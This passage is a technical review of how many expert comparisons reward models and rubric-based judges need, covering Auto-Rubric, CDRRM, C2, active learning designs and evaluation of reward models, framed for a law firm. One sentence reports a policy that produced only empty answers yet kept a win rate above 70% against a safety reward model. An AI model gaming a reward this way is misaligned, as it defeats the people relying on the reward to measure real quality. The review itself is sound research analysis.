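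Leaving out either the extra verdicts or the weighting reduced accuracy to between 66% and 68%, no better than the Bradley–Terry model. It's surprising that removing just one part lowered accuracy by 16 points or more. The baseline is also suspiciously weak. When Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of Bradley–Terry model on 3,000 general comparisons, it scored 47% and 44% on two general tests, worse than guessing. A better-trained baseline might have closed much of the 15-point gap. There is also no evidence that medicine needs 3,000 comparisons, because the paper's learning curve uses general data.

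A project may have to collect many more judgements than the number of clear comparisons it needs. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that experts found no significant difference in correctness in up to half of the medical answer pairs. If half the pairs are like this, 3,000 clear comparisons would take 6,000 expert judgements. This project therefore trained on synthetic comparisons first and saved the expert ones for the final stage.

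### Retrain, or use a general model?

A firm might not need to train its own reward model if a general one already judges well enough. One large study allows a direct comparison. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, paired papers from the same field and year and trained models to predict which had more citations. They had 720,341 comparisons, and accuracy kept improving throughout training. Alongside the text-based cases above, their results look like this:

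| Field | Comparisons | Smaller model before training | After training | Best large model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 3,000 | 51% | 83% | 81% (GPT-4o) |
| Chinese law | 39,000 | 76% | 79% | 87% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Short stories | 43,827 | 58% | 78% | 73% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Scientific papers | 720,341 | 70% | 83% | 82% (GPT-5.4) |

Training made the smaller model as good as the best large one, or slightly better, in every field except law. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old models, and a current one might beat the trained models in medicine and fiction as well as in law. Lower cost is probably the trained models' more lasting advantage, since a small model can score thousands of drafts cheaply.

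The rows aren't directly comparable, because the pairs in some tests are much closer in quality than in others. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) reports 72.5% accuracy for one reward model on 19,767 pairs of translations. The same model scored about 68% on the pairs closest in quality and 96% on those with the clearest difference. Scoring also differs, since Tong and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

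The choice of starting model often matters more than the amount of data. After training on the citation comparisons, Qwen2.5-7B reached 76.6% and Llama-3.1-8B only 57.9%. In Chinese law, the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3-8B beat the one built on Llama-3.1-8B by 7 points. However, language models specialised in a field are not necessarily better at judging answers in it. LegalOne-8B, which is specialised in law, judged legal answers slightly less accurately than the general Qwen3-8B.

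General comparisons can be a better starting point than a small specialised set. The Skywork model beat Huang and colleagues' best legal scalar model by 5 points without special training in law. In the Australian project, 1,600 general comparisons about using retrieved passages raised Ministral-8B's accuracy to 67.6%, compared with 61.9% for the original 940 legal comparisons, though with 156 test pairs that difference could be due to chance. Combining the general comparisons with the length-balanced legal ones gave the best result, 84.9%.

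Developers with plenty of specialised data also begin with general data. *Themis* (2026), a family of reward models for computer code, was trained first on more than 110,000 general and code-search comparisons, then on 354,000 about code. Wang and colleagues found the same order useful with forum votes. Neither legal team tried further training a strong general reward model on comparisons by lawyers, which is the obvious next step for a law firm.

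Chemistry is different because a reward model for text has no obvious way to score a molecule from a list of its properties. Choung et al. and Dang et al. both had to learn the chemists' preferences from scratch.

### When a narrow field needs less

A narrow field needs fewer comparisons when its experts judge by a few properties that the model can already measure. CheapVS meets this condition, which is why it did so well with only 960 comparisons. A subject that sounds narrow may not meet it. Chinese law, for example, includes reciting statutes, predicting sentences, weighing evidence and drafting indictments, and 39,000 comparisons did not cover all of that well. Using only expert judges doesn't guarantee that a field meets the condition either, as the designers' 1,063 choices show.

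The Australian project also tested its models on American law to see what they had learned from the comparisons. After training on the project's comparisons and the general ones, Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. Before training, it had answered "yes" to almost everything. On bar exam questions, which require more legal reasoning, it gained only 4.3 points, within the margin of error. Two larger starting models gained less than 3 points on either test, so the housing result may not be typical.

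I think a model can learn to check an answer against a passage it is given from fairly few comparisons, but would need many more to learn the law. It learns very little about what article 133 says from being told that one pleading is better than another. If a firm's reward model keeps missing wrong citations, giving it the text of the statute will probably help more than another thousand comparisons.

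## How few comparisons suffice when a strong language model does the judging?

A language model that has read statutes, judgments and textbooks can often tell a sound pleading from a poor one without any comparisons from lawyers. In Chinese law, for example, Qwen3-8B without further training judged answers at least as accurately as a scalar reward model trained from it on 39,000 comparisons. But the model doesn't know the firm's own priorities. The firm needs comparisons only to learn which criteria matter, and it can then write those criteria into a rubric for the model. Developers have reported good results from as few as 70 comparisons.

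### Why a rubric takes so little data

Suppose a language model could write $M$ different rubrics, and judging with one of them reproduces every expert choice. A rubric that gives the wrong answer on a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs has a chance of at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ of fitting $n$ random comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rubric that still fits the data therefore has an error rate below $\varepsilon$ once

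$$n \ge \frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Choosing from a million rubrics with an error rate of at most 10% and a 5% risk of failure takes about 170 comparisons. Choosing from a billion takes only about 70 more. If experts disagree and no rubric fits perfectly, it takes about 3,500 comparisons to get a similar guarantee that the chosen rubric's error rate is within 10 percentage points of the best one's.

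Pretraining has already reduced the effective dimension, so a language model proposes plausible rubrics first and may need far fewer comparisons. But the calculation assumes that the million rubrics include a good one and that the judge knows enough to apply it. For example, the rubric "cites the correct article" is little help to a judge that doesn't know the criminal code.

### From 70 comparisons to a rubric

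Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extracted a rubric from HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons between general chatbot answers. Their method, known as Auto-Rubric, trains no model. It works through the comparisons in batches of ten:

1. Qwen3-32B reads a prompt, both answers and the human choice, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice.
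2. The model judges the same pair with those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises them and tries again, up to ten times.
3. An algorithm adds the new criteria to the pool and keeps a small, varied subset.
4. When new batches stop adding variety, the model arranges the surviving criteria under five headings.

To measure variety, Xie and colleagues turn each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning. With the vectors as the columns of a matrix $E$, a set of $k$ criteria has a *coding rate* of

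$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 k}E^\top E\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now a tolerance, set to 0.5. If every vector has length 1, a single criterion scores 0.80. Adding an unrelated one raises the score to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. Adding a copy of either criterion to the unrelated pair lowers it to 1.07, so the algorithm can tell when it is only collecting repeats.

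The gain turned negative in the sixth batch, and the process stopped after the seventh. By then it had used 70 comparisons, or 1.5% of the data, and kept about 60 criteria. The five headings are very general: accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, completeness and consistency with the context.

This stopping rule measures whether the criteria still differ in meaning, not how accurate they are on held-out comparisons. A fault that decides one comparison in a hundred has a 49% chance of being absent from 70 random ones, and the rule would still stop. The check in the second step is also lenient, because it reuses the pair that produced the criteria. After repeated revision, the criteria explained 95.8% of the human choices. Annotators disagree often enough that some of those choices were probably mistakes for which the model had found a plausible justification.

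### What the 70 comparisons added

Xie and colleagues tested the rubric on four public benchmarks and compared the results with those of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models:

| Judge or reward model | Comparisons | RewardBench2 | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 0 | 74.4% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-8B with the rubric | 70 | 80.9% | 84.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2% | 82.0% |
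| Llama-3.1-8B, no rubric | 0 | 43.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with the rubric | 70 | 45.4% | 61.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama-3.1-8B | About 40 million | 86.5% | 90.9% |

The paper reports using roughly 370,000 times fewer comparisons than the 26 million behind the Skywork model. But Qwen3-8B had already matched that model on average without any comparisons, and the 70 comparisons then added 2.8 points. That gain is not noise, since five repetitions with different samples of comparisons gave nearly the same scores.

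The Llama rows are the best evidence that counting only the comparisons leaves out data the judge has already been trained on. With the same rubric, Llama-3.1-8B scored 35 points below Qwen3-8B on RewardBench2. The two models are about the same size, so the gap comes from their earlier training. After training on tens of millions of comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B became the best reward model in the table. A rubric reduces the number of comparisons needed only if the judge already has the skills those comparisons would teach.

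Some of the remaining gain is also available without comparisons. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 86.3% with no rubric, 87.8% with a general judging prompt written by people, and 88.9% with the extracted rubric. Putting five example comparisons directly into the prompt made both Qwen3-8B and Claude slightly worse.

The rubric was derived from general chat and helped most there. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, it raised accuracy on RM-Bench by 6.6 points for chat and by 2 to 3 points for mathematics and code. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that criteria from general chat may miss the nuances of highly specialised fields.

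### Where the data curves level off

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much data a trained version of this approach needs. Qwen3-235B first analyses each answer in a pair, quoting the passages that support its analysis, and then writes a short rubric that explains the difference. The researchers discard any rubric that fails to reproduce the recorded choice, and train the much smaller Qwen3-8B to write rubrics like the ones that remain.

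An untrained Qwen3-8B judge averaged 85.6% on three benchmarks when the rubric writer was trained on 1,000 examples, and 86.0% when it was trained on 12,000. Training the judge as well improved its accuracy up to about 3,000 examples, with no further gain up to 20,000. The way the large model wrote the rubrics mattered far more than their number. When it wrote them in one step, without the separate analysis, the average was 79.0%.

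These examples contain much more than the one bit of information in a human choice, because the large model adds several sentences about why one answer is better. The rubric writer is also given both answers, so it can aim a criterion at a flaw in one of them. In one published case, a long answer breaks off mid-sentence, and the rubric has a criterion against answers that do so. This leaves the judge little to decide, which may be why its curve flattens so early.

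The size of the improvement is uncertain too. Three research teams tested Qwen3-8B on the same two benchmarks, with and without their own rubric methods. (Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, used 5,000 comparisons.)

| Method | RewardBench, without and with rubrics | RM-Bench, without and with rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-Rubric | 92.9%, 93.5% | 86.9%, 88.3% |
| CDRRM | 79.7%, 92.0% | 74.7%, 85.8% |
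| C2 | 89.1%, 91.8% | 80.1%, 87.8% |

The final scores differ by at most 2.5 points, but the starting scores differ by 12 or 13. Xie and colleagues let the model reason before each verdict and took the majority of five verdicts on RewardBench, which may explain their high baseline. A firm should therefore get the best results it can from an untrained judge before attributing any improvement to its comparisons.

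### When a rubric makes the judge worse

Kawabata and Sugawara sorted rubrics by quality and tested them on 300 difficult pairs. Qwen3-8B, after training as a judge, was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. For Tulu3, a weaker model, the figures were 50.3%, 58.5% and 39.6%. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly on whether they separated the preferred answer from the other, so some of the difference in accuracy follows from the definition of a good rubric. Even so, a judge that simply follows its rubric can be less accurate than one without a rubric.

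C2 uses comparisons to teach the judge when to ignore a rubric. For each comparison, the model writes 16 rubrics, and C2 measures how far each one moves the model's verdict towards or away from the human-style label in the data. It keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubrics, which turns 5,000 comparisons into about 14,000 training examples. These are used to train one model to write helpful rubrics and the judge to identify misleading ones before relying on them. When nine in ten rubrics were bad, the Qwen3-8B judge trained this way was right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for an ordinary trained judge.

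Across four benchmarks, ordinary training on the 5,000 comparisons left Qwen3-8B's average unchanged at about 75%, while C2 raised it to 78.5%. For Tulu3, ordinary training gave 55.0% and C2 gave 58.3%, but giving the ordinarily trained judge rubrics from Qwen3-32B raised its score to 70.4%. The larger model's knowledge therefore improved the score several times as much as C2's better use of the comparisons did. As in CDRRM, the rubric writer saw both answers, so its rubrics may have conveyed its verdict as well as its criteria.

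### Expert criteria against a model's own

Pretraining may not supply all the criteria a strong language model needs to judge well. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,147 mostly general-domain pairs of answers, chosen because the worse answer often looked better. People wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Gemini-3-Flash picked the better answer 56.4% of the time with no rubric, 58.0% with a rubric it wrote itself and 85.3% with the human one.

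Auto-Rubric reached 56.8% accuracy with the same judge. Its rubrics contained 40% of the human criteria, and about three-quarters of its criteria matched no human criterion. It seems to have written criteria for each prompt here, so this does not directly test the 70-comparison rubric. Generating more rubrics barely helped, while two human criteria per prompt raised accuracy to 75.4%. Many of the missing criteria concerned when a response should hold back. For a prompt requesting code that converts every possible database query, a model's rubric required complete code, while the human rubric required the answer to admit that the task was impossible.

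HealthBench is a more specialised test, a set of health questions that each have their own rubric written by physicians. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) found that the rubrics Qwen3-14B wrote without examples matched the physicians' poorly. Showing the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions brought its own closer to theirs. A law firm could do the same with rubrics its lawyers had written for earlier cases.

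*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) tested whether answers that satisfy a model-written rubric also meet physicians' criteria. A language model edited answers to 105 HealthBench questions until each met every criterion in a model-written rubric. With rubrics from Opus-5, the edited answers gained a net 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had missed. With rubrics from two other recent models, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Answers edited to fail the model's rubric lost 55–70% of the physicians' criteria they had originally met.

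A model-written rubric may therefore be good enough for a firm to detect that its assistant has got worse, but still be a poor target for training. The physicians' rubrics are an imperfect standard, since they favoured physicians' own answers over deliberately poor ones only about 60% of the time. Neither medical study extracted its rubrics from comparisons, so while the studies show that a strong model still has expert criteria to learn, they don't show how many comparisons it would need to learn them.

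### Criteria that nobody has written down

A rubric may leave out some of what experts know, because it has to be written in words that the judge can apply. One of the Novartis chemists, for instance, may prefer a molecule without being able to say why. A trained reward model can learn such a preference from the molecules' structures.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) compares two language models' judgments of simulated moon landings with a hand-written reward. When one of two landers had crashed, the models almost always agreed with the reward. When one had come to rest and the other had run out of time, they agreed only 62–66% of the time, because the reward included details outside the stated goal. The models' choices were reasonable given what they knew. If those details were a firm's real priorities, the firm would need comparisons to reveal them.

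### Using and checking the judge

A judge that compares answers well may still score them badly one at a time, which is how reinforcement learning often uses a reward model. In Jiang, Dong and colleagues' *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), an untrained rubric system averaged 71.3% when it saw both answers and 42.1% when it scored each separately. Ties are a likely reason, because a rubric with five equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allows only six different scores. Jiang and colleagues get finer scores by subtracting the judge's probability of "no" from its probability of "yes" on each criterion. They then train the judge on comparisons.

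The firm also needs comparisons that weren't used to write the rubric, to measure how often the judge's verdicts match its lawyers'. With 200 such comparisons and an accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 5 points. Detecting a gain as small as Auto-Rubric's 2.8 points would take about 1,000 pairs if the judge's verdicts with and without the rubric differ on 10% of them, though the lawyers would only have to judge the 100 or so pairs on which the verdicts differ. That would still take more of their time than supplying the 70 comparisons behind the rubric.

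## How much is saved by choosing which comparisons to collect?

Lawyers' time is scarce whether their comparisons go into a rubric or a trained reward model, so a firm would like to spend it on the most informative comparisons. Reported savings range from nothing to a factor of ten, but nearly all come from experiments that used a model in place of human judges.

The firm can choose which prompts, or case files, to use. For each prompt, it can have the policy write several drafts and choose which pair to show a lawyer. It can also choose when to generate new drafts from the improving policy. Using what the reward model has learned so far to choose the next comparisons is called *active learning*.

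### A small design by hand

Suppose quality depends on two yes-or-no features: whether a draft answers the disputed evidence, and whether it mentions the mitigating circumstance. An early reward model gives each a weight of 1. The firm has several thousand unlabelled pairs and can collect 100 comparisons.

| Kind of pair | Share of the pool | Predicted split | What a comparison helps to estimate |
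|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts alike in both features | 60% | 50:50 | Nothing |
| Only the evidence differs | 20% | 73:27 | Weight on evidence |
| Only the mitigation differs | 10% | 73:27 | Weight on mitigation |
| One draft has the evidence, the other the mitigation | 5% | 50:50 | Difference between the weights |
| One draft has both, the other neither | 5% | 88:12 | Sum of the weights |

If $z_i$ is the difference between the two drafts' features in pair $i$, and $p_i$ the predicted probability that the first draft wins, the information in a set of comparisons is the matrix

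$$I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top.$$

A *D-optimal* design picks the pairs that make the determinant of this matrix as large as possible. The larger the determinant, the smaller the region of weights that remain plausible, as *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains. (That method also chooses which annotator should judge each pair.) With 100 comparisons, four designs give these results:

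| Design | Pairs it selects | Typical error, evidence | Typical error, mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The same mix as the pool | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Nearest ties | Only pairs with a predicted 50:50 split | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |
| Largest predicted gaps | Only pairs of both against neither | No estimate possible | No estimate possible |
| D-optimal | 50 of evidence against mitigation, 50 of both against neither | 0.26 | 0.26 |

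At best, the near-ties show whether evidence matters more than mitigation, but not whether lawyers value either one. At worst, the rule picks drafts that are alike in both features, because the model predicts an even split for those too. The D-optimal design combines close pairs with clear ones because each kind measures something the other can't.

Random selection would need about three and a half times as many comparisons to match the D-optimal design. Most of that difference comes from the 60% of pairs that provide no information. Without them, random selection would need only about 1.4 times as many. A firm's savings therefore depend largely on how many uninformative pairs its pool contains.

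The design also relies on the early model's predictions, so a firm needs some comparisons before it can plan the rest.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight selection rules on answers from three language models, with gold reward models as annotators. In each round they drew 500 random prompts, gathered 20,000 candidate pairs and used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 of them. They computed the information matrix from the final layer of a small reward network. The D-optimal rules produced the reward models that ranked new answers best and picked the best answers in best-of-500 selection, and their results varied least between runs. These rules also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts made every rule more efficient, and it helped the near-tie rule most.

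### Ten times fewer choices

The largest measured saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised training but no preference training. They simulated the human choices by scoring both answers with a reward model, which was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, and then drawing a choice with the Bradley–Terry probability.

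They used 200,000 varied training prompts, including writing, coding, mathematics and summarisation, with one choice for each prompt. They kept another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for testing. They scored the trained policy on the test prompts by the simulator's average probability that a person would prefer its answer to the starting policy's.

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

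1. *Offline*: the starting policy writes all the answers. The team trains a reward model on the choices, then optimises the policy against it.
2. *Periodic*: after every 400 batches of 64 choices, the team retrains the reward model and policy from their starting points on all the data so far. The new policy writes the next answers.
3. *Online*: the reward model and policy both change a little after every batch of 64. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the simulator compares a random two.
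4. *Information-directed*: this works like the online algorithm, but an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty determines which two of the 16 answers to compare.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for each answer. When they trained a policy directly on the choices, without a reward model, it did somewhat better than the offline policy but clearly worse than the online policy that used one.

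The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline algorithm with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work reported two- to five-fold savings on a narrower range of prompts. A law firm's prompts are narrower still, so those smaller figures may be more relevant.

The paper's 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the win rate after $n$ choices with the curve

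$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for the offline and information-directed algorithms. The curves imply that a million choices with the better algorithm would match a billion offline. That takes the offline curve 5,000 times beyond its data, and the answer is very sensitive to $b$. A tenfold saving at 20,000 choices and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm. If it were 1.9 times as large, the saving at a million would be about 340-fold.

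### How disagreement selects a pair

To estimate uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks, or heads, to the reward model's main network. Each head adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one. All the heads are trained on the same choices, so their outputs become similar for answers like those already compared. For unfamiliar answers, the fixed random networks still make the outputs differ. The heads account for less than 5% of the model's parameters.

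Sixteen answers make 120 pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the first answer wins, and the algorithm selects the pair for which these probabilities have the largest variance. Consider three pairs:

| Pair | Heads' predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drafts with the same content | All 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A clearly better draft and a poor one | All 95% | 95% | 0 |
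| Two drafts that differ in an unfamiliar way | Half 90%, half 10% | 50% | 0.16 |

A near-tie rule uses only the average prediction, so it can't separate the first pair from the third. The variance can be used to distinguish a pair that is known to be close from one whose outcome the model hasn't yet learned to predict.

One of the paper's examples is a prompt to identify the sentiment of a remark about water in food. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding pairs in which both responses mean the same thing.

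### What the improving policy contributes

The tenfold figure combines the benefits of online collection and uncertainty. Only the step from the third algorithm to the fourth measures the value of uncertainty, and Asghari and colleagues don't say how many choices that step saves. They report that online collection and uncertainty both brought large gains.

Even the step from offline to online changes more than the source of the answers. The offline algorithm trained its policy on random pairs of answers. The online algorithm also used the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of 16, including answers to extra prompts that the simulator never judged. Some of the saving may therefore come from better use of the reward model, which a firm could do without changing the comparisons it collects.

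*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of fresher answers from the effect of choosing which to compare, though more roughly. It uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Over three rounds of fresh answers, plain online DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.4% after the first round to 72.5% after the third. Adding a bonus for answers unlike those already compared brought it to 74.1%. The later rounds also added data, so the ten-point rise isn't all due to fresher answers, but the bonus clearly contributed much less.

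Their method also worked better when both answers came from the current policy than when one came from the previous policy and the other from the starting one. The final win rates were close, at 92.5% and 91.7%, but the average rewards were 0.21 and −2.63. Li and Yan's warning about drawing both answers from the current policy concerns a worst case, and this experiment did not test their alternative of comparing the current policy with the previous one.

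Refreshing the drafts is the easiest of the three choices for a firm to justify, because it needs no estimate of uncertainty and keeps the comparisons close to what the reward model will have to score. There is less evidence for choosing prompts. Asghari and colleagues left it for future work, and Shen and colleagues chose prompts only indirectly, through their rules for choosing pairs.

### A larger saving for the policy than for the reward model

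*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measured the two savings separately. It collected answers from 30 open language models to about 60,000 prompts, used several methods to select one pair of answers per prompt, and had a large language model judge the pairs. It then used each dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model.

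With the best selection rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better policy than 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, a saving of only a third. The table shows the gains over the starting model with all the data, in percentage points:

| How the pairs were selected | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
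|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest quality gap that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always one large and one small Qwen model | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Selecting the most uncertain pairs produced a worse policy than random selection did, though it raised the reward model's score by 1.9 points, just below the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Selecting pairs with a large plausible gap did much better on both measures.

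This is compatible with the rule that lopsided comparisons carry little information, because that rule is about estimating a reward model's weights, whereas DPO learns directly from the better answer and needs a worse one to contrast it with. Two strong answers provide little contrast, and the judge is more likely to mislabel them. Even for the reward model, the best selection rule was to pick pairs by the gap that was possible given the uncertainty, which didn't simply repeat comparisons whose outcome was already known.

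The Qwen pairs in the last row gave the best policy with DPO, but a much worse reward model than random pairs did, and their advantage disappeared with two other policy-training methods. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety. Their own gap-based rules worked with all three methods. But every test started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so a firm that later changes its base model can't be sure that pairs chosen for the old one will still be the most useful.

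Selected pairs are also unsuitable for testing because they are chosen to be unusually close or unusually clear, so accuracy on them doesn't indicate accuracy on ordinary drafts. Adaptive pairing distorted the reliability figures for exam scripts in a similar way. The firm should set aside a random sample of pairs for testing before it begins selecting.

### When random pairs do as well

The most direct evidence against active selection comes from Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, so both the random and the selected pairs came from the current policy. Their active method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were most varied, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The table gives win rates on prompts that test harmlessness, averaged over three runs:

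| Policy | Skywork as judge: random, active | GPT-5-mini as judge: random, active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1%, 72.7% | 85.5%, 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9%, 61.5% | 85.1%, 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 73.6%, 72.7% | 68.5%, 65.1% |

Active selection was never clearly better here and was sometimes much worse. It helped mainly where training was unstable. When a safety-specific reward model judged Gemma-2B's answers, random selection lowered accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, though the change varied enormously between runs, while active selection left accuracy unchanged. In one run with the same reward model, Gemma-2B ended up producing only empty answers but still had a win rate above 70%.

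Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's answers are already varied enough for random pairs to train it well. This fits the worked example, where random pairs lost most of their disadvantage once the useless pairs were removed. However, Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which didn't use ensemble disagreement.

They also object that active selection took 20 times as long, at 181 seconds per cycle instead of 9. The delay matters when a model supplies the labels, but much less when a law firm's lawyers do, because a lawyer may need more than three minutes to read a single pleading.

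Whether selection helps at all can depend on the rule used. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared three rules on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, with 60 comparisons per task. Each rule was combined with five ways of estimating uncertainty. Only one rule, *information gain*, did at least as well as random selection with all five. Information gain is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. For the third pair in the earlier table, it is 1 bit minus 0.47, or 0.53 bits, and for the other two pairs it is zero.

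Zhou and Biyik also tried labels from crowdworkers, and none of the methods predicted those well. They attribute this to differences between the annotators' preferences, which a model of a single annotator can't represent. This seriously limits the other results too, because the simulated judges behind the large savings each apply one consistent standard. If a firm's lawyers disagree, its algorithm may keep choosing the pairs that divide them. I would therefore budget for randomly chosen pairs and not count on any saving.

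### Experts and the live loop

Asghari and colleagues' algorithm updates the policy after every 64 choices, so 20,000 choices take more than 300 rounds. The simulator responds immediately, but lawyers would take longer because they have other work. Even a project with 1,000 comparisons would need 16 rounds, and the drafts for each new round would have to wait until the slowest lawyer had finished the previous one.

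Larger batches reduce the waiting. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy generate candidate pairs without labels until the determinant of a simplified information matrix has grown by a fixed factor. They can do this because their version of the matrix depends only on the features, not on which option people prefer. The algorithm then builds a batch for people to judge in parallel by repeatedly adding the pair that raises the determinant most, which achieves at least 63% of the best possible information gain. They prove that the number of batches grows in proportion to the number of features, but only logarithmically with the number of candidate pairs.

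In their theory, the number of comparisons required in the worst case still grows in proportion to the number of training rounds, whichever pairs the algorithm chooses, so choosing pairs isn't guaranteed to reduce it. But in a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, again with synthetic preferences, the selected comparisons gave the best performance with far fewer judgements.

### Getting more from each comparison

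A firm that can't run a loop can still use information about how strong each preference is. *ResponseRank* does this without choosing any pairs. Suppose four lawyers judge each of two pairs. They split 4–0 on the first and 3–1 on the second, so the first score gap, $s_1$, should be larger than the second, $s_2$. The method trains the reward model to maximise

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

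The first factor is higher when the model puts the 4–0 pair's gap further above both the 3–1 pair's gap and zero. The second is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for the 3–1 pair. If the gap is 2 for the 4–0 pair and 1 for the 3–1 pair, the product is 0.49. If the gaps are swapped, it is 0.22. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives 0.64 in both cases because it doesn't account for which preference was stronger.

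The experiments used real judgements by 227 crowdworkers, four per pair. Measuring the strength of a preference by how much annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3 points and produced the 30% saving in pairs mentioned earlier. Using annotators' own ratings of a preference as "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Response time didn't help, perhaps because annotators were also writing justifications.

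The firm therefore needs fewer pairs, but not necessarily fewer judgements. If it already collects several judgements on each pair, it needs no extra ones. If it now collects one on each of 1,000 pairs, switching to four on each of 700 would raise the total from 1,000 judgements to 2,800.

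## Does held-out accuracy predict the quality of the trained policy?

Held-out accuracy is a fairly good predictor of how well a reward model will pick the best of several answers. It is a much weaker predictor of the quality of a policy trained with reinforcement learning, where it is mostly useful for ruling out reward models that are too poor to use.

Developers would like to rely on held-out accuracy because measuring it takes little time or money. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) reports that testing an average 8-billion-parameter reward model on its benchmark took about eight minutes, while training one policy took two days on 16 processors. Afterward, a law firm would also have to pay its lawyers to judge the policy's drafts.

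### Ten reward models and a known truth

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 public comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold one and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings.

In each pairing, accuracy was the share of RewardBench pairs on which the copy agreed with the gold model. To measure the outcome, they optimised one policy against the copy and another against the gold model itself, and computed

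$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the one optimised against the copy, and $\pi^*$ the one optimised against the gold model. The ratio is 1 if the copy works as well as the truth, 0 if the policy gains nothing, and negative if the policy gets worse. They tried best-of-1,280 and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty:

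| How accuracy relates to the outcome | Best-of-1,280 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated) | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Chance that the more accurate of two reward models gives the better policy | 83% | 73% |
| Average finish of the most accurate model's policy (1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third) | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The second row converts Kendall's $\tau$, another of their statistics, into the share of pairs in the same order, $(1+\tau)/2$. A firm that always chose the more accurate of two such reward models would be wrong about one time in six with best-of-N and more than one time in four with reinforcement learning. In the third row, a random choice among nine would score about 0.31.

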